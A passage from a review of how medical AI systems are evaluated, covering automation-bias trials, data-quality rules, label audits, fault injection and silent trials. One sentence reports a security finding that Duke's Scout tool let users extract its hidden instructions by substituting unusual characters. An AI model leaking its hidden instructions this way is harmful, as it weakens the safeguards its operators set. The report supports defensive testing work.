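| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 |
| Model drift | 4 | 2 |
| Integration, such as outdated documents in a search | 10 | 4 |
| Infrastructure, such as a server running out of memory | 4 | 0 |
| All | 36 | 19 |

The differences between the rows make sense, because standard dashboards measure infrastructure. The 53% is weaker evidence because it includes five evaluation failures, which had to count as undetected since Bajaj defines that category as a breakdown of the measurements themselves. Without them, the undetected share is 14 of 31, or 45%.

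The sample is not random either. It underrepresents failures that an alarm catches within minutes, because these rarely reach a court or a newspaper, and it excludes failures that nobody has discovered. The first omission raises the share and the second lowers it. Even a random sample of 36 would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. In one incident, a lawyer filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and presumably nobody had set up any monitoring that could have failed.

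Bajaj, the paper's sole author, judged alone whether each incident had raised an alarm. Pandey, whose work the paper cites as evidence, labelled 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj on every one, but labelled only the kind of failure. The paper's abstract refers to 50 real-world incidents, but 14 of these are composites that Bajaj assembled from anonymized patterns of failure at companies. The 53% figure excludes these composites.

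Bajaj cites Pandey for empirical data in which accuracy stayed at 0.86 to 0.88 while the diversity of a system's outputs fell 6.5-fold, but these numbers come from a simulation. Pandey generated five weekly batches of 100 recommendations, drawing the first two from 20 categories, the next two from 8 and the last from 3. The diversity score is the number of categories divided by the number of outputs, so it had to fall from 0.20 to 0.03 (closer to 6.7-fold). Pandey also set the accuracy at 0.86 to 0.88. The simulation illustrates how accuracy can stay steady while outputs become repetitive, but it is not evidence that this happened anywhere. Pandey also describes a real recommendation system with the same problem, which staff took one to two weeks to confirm, but provides no data from it.

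### Compliance records as evidence of performance

Organizations sometimes judge a system by records they keep for a regulator. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that such records can be accurate and still be a poor measure of how well a system performs. Their example is self-driving cars, which act rather than advise, but the argument also applies to decision support.

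Companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report disengagements, the occasions when the automated system switched off or a test driver took over. Suppose one company tests on quiet suburban roads and reports 10 disengagements in 100,000 miles, while another tests in a busy city centre and reports 40. The second company may still have the better system, because city driving is harder. Crash reports to the federal regulator don't include the miles driven, so a fleet that drives ten times as far will probably report more crashes even if it is safer per mile.

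Lin and colleagues describe four ways the records can fail to match the claim. The recorded event may not represent the ability in question, nobody may have counted the opportunities for it to occur, systems may operate under different conditions, and organizations may differ in what they record. They propose an "evaluation contract" that states how a comparison handles each of these points before anyone draws conclusions from the data. They support their argument with examples but do not measure how often people misuse compliance data.

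The equivalent record in a hospital might be a log showing that a clinician approved every AI recommendation. The log proves that someone could have stopped a wrong recommendation, but not that they would have noticed it. Experiments can test whether clinicians notice, because the researchers know which advice is wrong.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the largest effects, found by Dratsch and colleagues in a study where 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers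 and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2023 randomized study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations for written cases. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not eliminate the effect. People also defer to wrong advice from other people. In a study described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Gaube and colleagues used only human-written advice but labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label.

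More recent trials use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly selected half of the physicians. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

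The group with the errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians in the group with the errors also got the top diagnosis right less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both had correct advice, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. Part of that gap reflects the help the comparison group got from correct advice, rather than harm from wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below it.

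In the Pakistani trial, 20 hours of training did not prevent the problem. Both groups had received the training, so the trial cannot show how much it helped.

### What helps reviewers catch errors

Explanations can make doctors more accurate without making them better at rejecting wrong advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help.

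When the model's diagnosis was wrong, however, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses did worse, giving its wrong first entry as their answer 63% to 80% of the time. The three kinds of output were wrong about partly different cases, so these rates are only roughly comparable. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find the model's errors, but given these rates, most of the benefit seems to have come from something else, such as greater trust in correct diagnoses. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases instead of 75%.

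Source citations can help or mislead a reviewer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians first answered dermatology questions on their own. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their original answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

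| | At least one source seemed to support the AI's answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The 92% is good evidence that reviewers can catch errors when they have formed their own opinion first and have something to check the advice against. But of the 17 times physicians gave up a correct answer because of wrong advice, 15 came after they had judged that a source supported the advice. The researchers did not randomize the sources, so the sources may not have caused these changes. A physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

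A warning about the particular case can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which were deliberately wrong in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

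The trial did not test the two kinds of information separately. The case-by-case rating is more likely to have caused the improvement, because the benchmark figure is the same for right and wrong recommendations. The trial also did not test whether a model's stated confidence in its own answers would help.

Experienced reviewers also do better, as the mammography study found. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to advice that is harder to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Experiments may not capture these conditions well. In both trials with deliberate errors, half of the recommendations were wrong, and doctors may be less alert on a ward where the advice is nearly always right.

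The experiments also tested doctors in a relatively easy situation. The case descriptions were correct and only the advice was wrong, so a doctor who read the case carefully could find the error. If the chart itself is wrong, a careful doctor may reach the same wrong conclusion as the model, and so may three other models given the same chart. When software has filled in a normal creatinine of 1.0 for a patient whose kidneys are failing, the model's low risk estimate, the doctor's reading of the chart and a green traffic light will all agree. To catch the error, the doctor needs information from outside the chart, such as seeing at the bedside that the patient has passed hardly any urine.

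## Checking data and labels before deployment

A doctor may have no way to notice an error once it is in the chart, so it is worth looking for errors before anyone relies on the system. A team can check incoming data with automatic rules and have people recheck some outcome labels. It can also enter deliberate errors into the finished system and see how it responds.

### Checks on incoming data

Schema and range rules are the easiest checks to run because they need only the record itself. A schema rule requires each field to exist and to hold the right type of data, such as a number for creatinine. *Optimizing adolescent HIV care*, a review of medical records in Zambia, gives typical examples of range rules: no birth date may be in the future, and a CD4 immune cell count should be between about 0 and 3,000. These rules do not catch wrong values that are plausible.

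Rules that compare data fields catch some of the plausible errors. The Zambian review also checks a patient's age at the start of treatment against the birth and treatment dates, since all three can be in range and still contradict each other. Hospital laboratories use a similar rule called a delta check, which compares a result with the same patient's previous one. Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics of the Croatian Society*, advise using it for tests that vary much less within a person than between people. Creatinine varies by 4.4% within a person and 16.2% between people, so another patient's result tends to stand out. A mix-up is harder to spot with potassium, which varies by 3.9% within a person and 5.3% between people.

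A delta check needs a recent earlier result, and a large change may be real. Some errors also look like ordinary illness. If a nurse draws blood close to a drip, the fluid dilutes the sample and all the cell counts fall together. In *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026) used a model to look for this pattern in a year of results from two American institutions. The model flagged about 2% of the blood counts that had both an earlier and a later count for comparison. The laboratories had reported all the flagged counts without comment.

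The median dilution was 13% to 14%, enough to make a hemoglobin of 8.0 read as about 7.0, the most common threshold for a transfusion. Maucione and colleagues judged that 6% to 9% of the transfusions they could assess were potentially unnecessary. Their method relies on the values rebounding in the next blood count, so it cannot stop the first wrong result from reaching a doctor.

Comparing records with an independent source can reveal missing data. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* compared hospital records in Florida with Medicare claims. It defined completeness as the share of patients with an item in their claims who also had that item in their hospital record. If claims show diabetes in 100 patients and hospital records show it in 80 of them, completeness is 80%. Undiagnosed diabetes appears in neither source, so it does not affect the figure.

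An age limit sets how old a value may be before the system stops using it. The decay model for stale records gives a way to choose one. If facts change at a rate r a year and the team will accept a share q of wrong records at the limit, the maximum age in years is

n = −ln(1 − q) ÷ r

If the accepted chance that a fact has changed is 5% (q = 5%), facts that change at 20% a year need rechecking after about three months, and facts that change at 3% a year after about 20 months. A fact's age should be counted from when someone measured it, not from when the software last sent it. An age limit does not catch facts that change before they reach it.

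Comparing the number of records with the number expected can catch lost or duplicated records. Suppose software joins a patient's two drug orders to her three blood tests using only her patient number. The result has six rows, and adding up the doses gives three times the true total. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026) calls this a fan trap and notes that schema checks miss it, as do tests on small samples where each patient has one order and one test. Comparing the number of orders before and after the join exposes it. The counts can still match if one record is lost and another duplicated, so the team should compare record IDs too.

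Finally, the team can trace a value back to its origin, for example by matching each creatinine result to a numbered blood sample in the laboratory's system. A value that software filled in by default will have no matching sample. Tracing does not catch errors made while drawing the blood.

### Warnings and blocks

A warning lets a value reach the model and notifies someone, while a block keeps the value from the model until someone checks it. The table shows how a short set of rules handles three bad records from an invented hospital feed of creatinine results.

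- Record A contains a normal result of 88.4 micromoles per litre, mislabelled as mg/dL. The patient's previous result was 1.0 mg/dL.
- Record B contains a creatinine of 1.0 that the feed sent again this morning. The blood is three days old, and the patient's kidneys have failed since.
- Record C contains a creatinine of 1.0 for a newly admitted patient, but the blood came from the person in the next bed. The patient's true level is 4.0.

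| Rule | If it fails | Record A | Record B | Record C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value is a number and the unit is mg/dL | Block | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The value is between 0.2 and 25 | Block | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| The blood was drawn after admission and before the result | Block | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The value is within 50% of any other result from the previous five days | Warning | **Fail** | Pass | Not run |
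| The blood is less than 24 hours old | Block | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| The sample number exists in the laboratory's system | Block | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Record C passes the checks because its value is real, recent and traceable, and there is no earlier result to compare it with. A correct sample the next day would trigger the warning, but a day late. According to *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, about 1 in 1,000 sample tubes are estimated to contain blood from the wrong patient, and this estimate is too low because of under-reporting.

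Rules that block wrong results also block some correct ones, and staff have to investigate both. Suppose the feed carries 10,000 results a day, 20 of them wrong, and the rules block 15 of those along with 1% of the correct results. Staff then have about 115 blocked results to investigate each day, about 100 of which are correct. *PrismaDV* (2026) describes the same trade-off in business data, where rules that are too strict cause alert fatigue and rules that are too general miss errors specific to the field.

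False blocks also affect some patients more than others. An upper limit of 10 for creatinine would block real results from people with severe kidney failure, who may need the score most. Rimac and colleagues list limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles of past results as an option, which would stop about 10% of results. In their scheme, however, a specialist reviews each stopped result, and a critical one has to reach the doctor immediately.

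How the software handles a blocked value matters as much as the rule that blocks it. If a patient's creatinine of 4.0 mg/dL arrives as 353.6 because of a unit error, the range rule blocks it. If the software then substitutes a normal value of 1.0, users can no longer see the error. It would be safer to withhold the score and show that there is no usable creatinine value.

### Data-quality scores that look healthy

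Teams often summarize such checks in a score, usually the number of items that satisfy a rule divided by the number the rule applies to. International standards define dozens of these scores but often don't specify how to decide whether an item satisfies the rule. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) describes software that learns the rules from clean data and was tested on data with deliberately added errors.

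One test used 745,380 synthetic patient records and a model that predicts which patients will fall. The researchers trained the model on clean records, then corrupted the test records by deleting procedures and nursing assessments, swapping fall-risk categories, subtracting 100 years from patients' ages and putting typos in diagnosis codes. The table compares clean data with data at the highest error rate, 50%.

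| Measure | Clean data | 50% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy range (numbers within the expected limits) | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Value completeness (fields that are filled in) | 0.583 | 0.340 |
| Value distribution (similarity to the clean data) | 0.997 | 0.949 |
| Syntactic accuracy (values that also occur in the clean data) | 1.000 | 0.975 |
| Format consistency (text in the expected format) | 1.000 | 0.993 |
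| Records that are not entirely empty | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| The model's AUROC | 0.879 | 0.776 |

A dashboard that averaged only value distribution, syntactic accuracy, format consistency and non-empty records would show 98% for the corrupted data. The accuracy range fell to 0.500 because age was the only numeric column with errors, and half of the ages had become impossible. Format consistency hardly changed because it detects only typos that break a code's format and is averaged over about 35 text columns. Even if a quarter of the diagnosis codes had an invalid format, the score would fall by only 0.007.

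The clean data scored only 0.583 for completeness because many fields are normally blank. A change from the usual score is therefore more informative than the score itself.

In another test, on a table of hospital data, the accuracy range also missed errors. Dividing half of the numbers by 100 did not change it, because the results were still within the limits. Replacing half of the text values with others from the same column lowered syntactic accuracy by only 0.004, but lowered a score based on relationships between columns by 0.887. A score that counts unique values rose as errors accumulated, because typos create new values.

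A lenient definition can also inflate a score. *Migrating longitudinal African mental health data* reports that 98% of checks passed and that completeness was 100%, but its definition of completeness accepts blank fields wherever the database format allows them. A team can find out which data errors change its own scores by corrupting a copy of its data and rescoring it, as Jung and colleagues did.

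### Auditing the labels

Automatic rules cannot establish whether a patient labelled as having sepsis really had it, so someone has to re-read the chart. Re-reading a random sample is enough to estimate how many labels are wrong. *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition*, a study of Japanese medical texts, reports that 8 of 200 random test cases (4%) needed a correction when they were re-read.

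If reviewers find k errors in n cases, the Wilson formula gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for the error rate:

(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k × (n − k) ÷ n + 0.96)) ÷ (n + 3.84)

For 8 errors in 200 cases, the estimated error rate is 4%, with an interval of 2.0% to 7.7%. For 32 errors in 800 cases, the estimate is still 4%, but the interval narrows to 2.8% to 5.6%.

A 4% error rate in labels can be serious when the condition is rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients have sepsis and 4% of labels are wrong in both groups. About 39 patients without sepsis are labelled as having it, along with 29 who do have it. A perfect model would appear to have only 43% sensitivity. Auditors should therefore also estimate the error rate separately among patients labelled as having sepsis.

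The reviewers should work independently and without seeing the original label or the model's output. Their raw agreement can mislead. If two reviewers each label 10% of charts as sepsis and agree on 90% of all charts, they would have agreed on 82% by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

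In this example, each reviewer confirms only half of the other's sepsis cases. If experts disagree that often, the definition of the target may need revising before anyone corrects the labels.

Re-reading only the cases where the model and the label disagree biases the result. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* had three epidemiologists re-read 84 images for the parasite that causes Chagas disease. They were unanimous on 82% of the images, with a kappa of 0.717. The panel sided with the model on nine of the 44 images where the model and the label disagreed. It also found the parasite in 5 of 20 images that both the model and the label had called parasite-free. An audit of the disagreements alone would have raised the model's score and missed those five errors.

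The cases that models get wrong are not representative of a whole dataset. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined ImageNet, a widely used set of labelled photographs. Of the images that all 66 models in one group got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Checking suspicious cases is a good way to find errors to correct, but estimating how common errors are in the whole dataset requires a random sample.

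### Audits that changed scores and rankings

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues audited MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether language models can calculate medical risk scores from a patient's notes. GPT-4 had extracted the data behind the benchmark's labels. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) estimates that at least 27% of the test labels are wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. Scoring newer models against the original labels understated their accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points.

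Most of the corrected labels came from another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so part of that gain could reflect errors that AI models share. Physicians checked 50 of the cases where the old and new labels differed most. They agreed with 74% of the new labels and 20% of the old ones, which supports the correction but does not mean that only 20% of all the original labels were right.

Wrong labels change a ranking only if they lower some systems' scores more than others'. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of the examples in one test set for systems that turn questions into database queries, and in 62.8% of those in another. After Jin and Zhu corrected 100 random examples from the larger collection that the first set came from, some of the 16 systems moved by as many as nine places in the ranking. One system, CHESS,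 rose from seventh to first as its accuracy went from 62% to 81%.

The small sample of 100 examples does not by itself explain the change. With the original labels, the ranking on those examples was close to the ranking on the full collection (a correlation of 0.85). After the corrections, the correlation fell to 0.32. Some corrections also changed the wording of the questions, so clearer questions may account for part of the improvement.

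Accounting for label errors sometimes barely changes a ranking. Guo found that 32% of the ImageNet images in a test called ImageNet-Hard had no correct label among the accepted answers. Rescoring that part of the test changed the best model's accuracy by one percentage point and moved each of the top ten models by at most two places.

A very high score can be a warning sign. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that 10.5% of the labels in a popular collection of scanned documents are wrong. One model scored 98.8% on this collection. If the test portion has the same error rate, that model must have reproduced at least 89% of the wrong labels.

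### Checking when each input became available

A timestamp audit checks for leakage by rebuilding each record as it stood when the decision had to be made. The team picks a prediction time for each past case, removes everything stored after that time, and tests the model again. If the AUROC drops, the model was probably relying on information it will not have once deployed.

The time attached to a value can be misleading. For example, a blood culture taken at 8:00 on Monday may not show bacteria until Wednesday, but the laboratory may file the result under Monday at 8:00. If the team filters data by the filed time, a model predicting at noon on Monday would receive Wednesday's result. Corrections cause a similar problem if the database overwrites the old value but keeps its original time. The team then needs a log of changes or a saved copy of the earlier record.

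Timestamps do not show which inputs reflect a doctor's suspicion, so the team should also run the test using only the scores from before the first sign of treatment, as Kamran and colleagues did.

If a suspicious input has no useful timestamp, the team can train a simple model on that input alone and see how well it predicts the target. For example, 92% of the documents in the RVL-CDIP dataset have identification codes that were added during litigation. A model that used only those codes identified the type of document with 69% accuracy, although a new document would not have such a code. The audit also showed that 35.2% of test pages had a near-duplicate in the training data.

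Known label errors can also be used to check for leakage, because a model is unlikely to reproduce them unless it was exposed to them. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) found that the output of one model used to rate answers matched 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. Land considers this consistent with exposure to the benchmark or excessive tuning to it.

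### Feeding the system deliberate errors

Fault injection tests whether the whole system responds correctly when something is wrong, while data rules and audits examine its parts. The team copies a correct case, changes one thing, and writes down the expected response before running it. For example, the team might delete a creatinine result, or replace it with another patient's result or one from last week. The expected response could be a block, a warning or no score.

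Rimac and colleagues recommend testing software with simulated patients before a laboratory lets it release results automatically. Staff enter absurd, missing and critical values for these patients, and test each limit with values below, at and above it. No real result may go out during the test.

The same set of cases should include unaltered records, because a system that objects to everything would catch every fault. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, therefore measures

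Δ = share of faulty cases flagged − share of matching correct cases flagged

Ghafouri put single errors, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check, into 416 records of AI agents working with patient data. Six language models judged whether each agent had acted safely. When they received only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of correct cases, and Δ was about zero. When they also received the agent's actions and the data it had retrieved, they flagged 7% of correct cases, and Δ rose to 0.81 for errors that left the final answer unchanged.

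The test's original grading program accepted all 38 cases in which a laboratory check had been skipped. Combining the language models with a stricter rule-based checker caught 97% of the injected errors. The combination may catch a smaller share of naturally occurring errors, because Ghafouri had used the same checker to select the correct cases and its rules cover many of the injected errors. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) applies the idea to faulty data sources by giving agents information that is outdated, incomplete or about the wrong patient. It checks the patient's record as well as the agent's answer, since an agent can report success after changing the wrong thing.

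Hospitals need to run these tests on their own installation. The Leapfrog Group, an American organization that rates hospitals, runs a test in which staff enter fictitious patients into the live record system and try to order unsafe drugs for them. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that a commercial drug database caught 94% of the unsafe orders in this test with every alert switched on. Hospitals using the same database caught an average of 65.7% in 2018, ranging from 24% to 100%. For drugs unsuitable for the patient's age, the average was 22%.

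The brand of record system explained about 0.1% of the variation between hospitals, so Co and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how each hospital configured the database. The score counts unsafe orders caught but not needless alerts on safe ones, so 94% is not a target for every hospital. It still shows that a vendor's test result can be correct for the product but greatly overstate how well it works at a particular hospital.

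## Trials on live data before anyone relies on the system

Fault injection uses made-up cases. A silent trial runs the finished system on real local patients and data but hides its output from decision-makers, which shows how the system performs before its advice affects anyone.

### The steps of a silent trial

The team first freezes the system, because retraining the model or changing a data link partway through the trial would mix results from two different systems. When Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 of the Epic model silently at Mass General Brigham, they kept the model, its training settings and its calibration unchanged.

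The team then writes down the target, the threshold and the criteria for failure. People who choose these after seeing the results can often find a definition or threshold that makes the system look good. For example, when Dutta and colleagues varied the definition of sepsis, the AUROC for the same scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital might decide in advance not to launch a sepsis model if more than 2% of the scheduled scores fail to arrive, or if the model flags fewer than half of the sepsis cases before a doctor orders treatment.

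Next, the system runs on the live feed, where it has to recognize eligible patients, fetch their data and return a result while it is still useful. In a test on past records, all the values are already in place. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, present software that manages silent trials of AI for microscope images of tissue. It logs each case from discovery to result, so a hospital can count failed runs and cases that never got a result, and measure how long each result took.

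Because the output is hidden, the team can also fairly compare when each alert fired with when a doctor first ordered treatment. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends reporting how often the score crossed the threshold before clinicians recognized the change, and how much earlier.

Finally, the team decides whether to launch the system, fix and retest it, or drop it, and they need enough cases to make that decision. To estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs about 369 sepsis cases (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.05²). The three Tufts hospitals, where Tuttle and colleagues studied version 2 in silent mode, had 1,049 cases in 11 weeks, so they would have reached that number in about four weeks. A small hospital with 3,000 admissions a year and the same sepsis rate would need almost four years. After one year, its margin of error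 would still be about ten percentage points.

### A silent trial that exposed a file format

Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney caused by urine not draining properly. In some infants it goes away, while others need surgery. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts from ultrasound images which kidneys will need surgery. They set its threshold beforehand, aiming for 90% sensitivity.

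| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with age and side of the body as extra inputs | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with images converted to the original format | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

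In the first silent trial, from August to December 2020, the model scored all 523 kidneys above the threshold. It therefore flagged every case that needed surgery, so a hospital that tracked only sensitivity would have seen a perfect result.

The researchers suspected a change in the patients, who were younger on average than those in the original data (35 weeks compared with 61). But giving the model each child's age and the side of the affected kidney hardly helped. Most of the problem came from the file format, which was JPEG for the original images and PNG for the new ones. JPEG compression alters the fine detail of an image, and the model had apparently come to depend on those alterations. A test on the original data could not have revealed the problem, because all of those images were JPEGs.

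The AUROC of 0.84 was weak evidence that the repair worked, since the researchers had found the repair by experimenting on those same cases. They therefore retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial. The second trial's AUROC of 0.92 may be somewhat too high, because infants with this condition usually have a new scan every three to six months and some may have been in both trials.

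### How hospitals use silent trials

Campanella and colleagues report that a recent review found 75 silent trials of medical AI in 16 countries. There are no formal guidelines for running these trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Lana Tikhomirov, who led the review, said that some trials used metrics that weren't clinically useful, while others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. A vendor's claim that its product passed a silent trial therefore means little unless the vendor also states the target, the threshold and the criteria for failure.

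These trials also go by other names. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one at a British hospital as an evaluation in "shadow mode". The hospital used the results to help choose the system's settings and prepare its safety case, a document explaining why the system is safe enough to use.

### Why a result from another hospital is not enough

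Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model worked better in some hospitals than in others. To find out why, researchers studied more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022, Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases.

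Version 2 shows a similar pattern within one health system. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.95 for emergency patients classed as less urgent on arrival, but 0.74 for those who needed immediate care. A hospital that takes the sickest patients in its region should therefore expect a lower AUROC than one that sends them elsewhere. Nine hospitals are too few to show which of the three factors matters most, because a hospital with many cancer patients is also likely to have more sepsis and more patients with several conditions.

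Thresholds don't transfer between health systems either. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with version 2, the health systems that Wong and colleagues studied needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37.

In *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) reviewed 34 studies and calculated a pooled AUROC of 0.913, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933. That interval describes the average across settings. A hospital about to install a model needs the prediction interval, which is the range in which the AUROC would probably fall in a new setting. It ran from 0.660 to 0.983, so a model could be excellent or close to useless at that hospital, and the hospital would have to test it locally to find out.

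### How many hospitals test their models

Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from the company that supplied their record system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to test their models, according to a University of Minnesota research brief. Hospitals with few resources often buy ready-made models, which may not suit their patients.

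Testing has since become more common. Among hospitals that used machine learning, the share that evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. The share that did so for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%.

These figures come from hospitals' own answers, and a hospital that once calculated an AUROC could count that as an evaluation. In interviews with 27 American health care leaders in May and June 2026, 92% of the organizations with AI from outside companies reported evaluating it. But TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* notes that only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated environment for such tests, and that some used "validation" to mean checking that a workflow worked, while others meant tracking accuracy,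 bias and drift over time.

The national figures also include little about whether hospitals test language models. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share in 2024. The study did not measure how many had tested it.

### From silent trial to staged release

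Nobody sees the output during a silent trial, so the trial can't show whether staff would ignore correct alerts or follow wrong ones.

Some technical problems also appear only in use. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, introduced AI Consult, a language-model tool that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit. During an introductory period before the main evaluation, observers watching clinicians at work found that slow systems kept many of them from getting the tool's feedback in time. Testing before launch had not shown this, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025).

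Staged release limits the damage from such problems by giving the system to a few users first. *Phorecaster365* (2026) proposes a path with five stages for software that forecasts drug sales:

1. Test the software on artificial data, including how it behaves when something fails.
2. Run it on past company data and compare it with established forecasting methods.
3. Run it on live data without using its forecasts.
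4. Let a limited group of planners use it for certain products, under review rules set in advance.
5. Put it into regular use, with monitoring and a way to suspend it or go back to an earlier release.

A component that fails at one stage can return to an earlier one. The paper presents only artificial data so far, so the later stages are still a plan.

Duke's health system has completed a similar sequence with Scout, a language-model tool that searches patients' records and summarizes what it finds. In a randomized trial from September to December 2025, staff in seven specialties finished tasks faster with Scout, and their work was no less accurate or complete. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) reports that a security review then found problems the trial had not been designed to catch. For example, users could substitute unusual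 characters to extract more of Scout's hidden instructions than intended. Duke's developers resolved these problems before giving the whole health system access.

A hospital that releases a system in stages can test whether it works by choosing the order of wards at random, then comparing wards that have the system with wards still waiting for it. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. Without random ordering, the most enthusiastic wards may go first, and their patients may do better for reasons unrelated to the system. The design suits hospitals that intend to give every ward the system anyway, but the analysis has to allow for changes over time, such as a winter with more infections.

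### The mammography trial and the choice of outcome

A randomized trial is only as informative as the outcome it measures. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should start from the patient outcome they want to improve and work backwards to the model. A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows how much the choice of outcome matters.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) compared radiologists using AI with the usual reading by two radiologists without it, in about 106,000 women. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, with no more false alarms. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant and could be due to chance.

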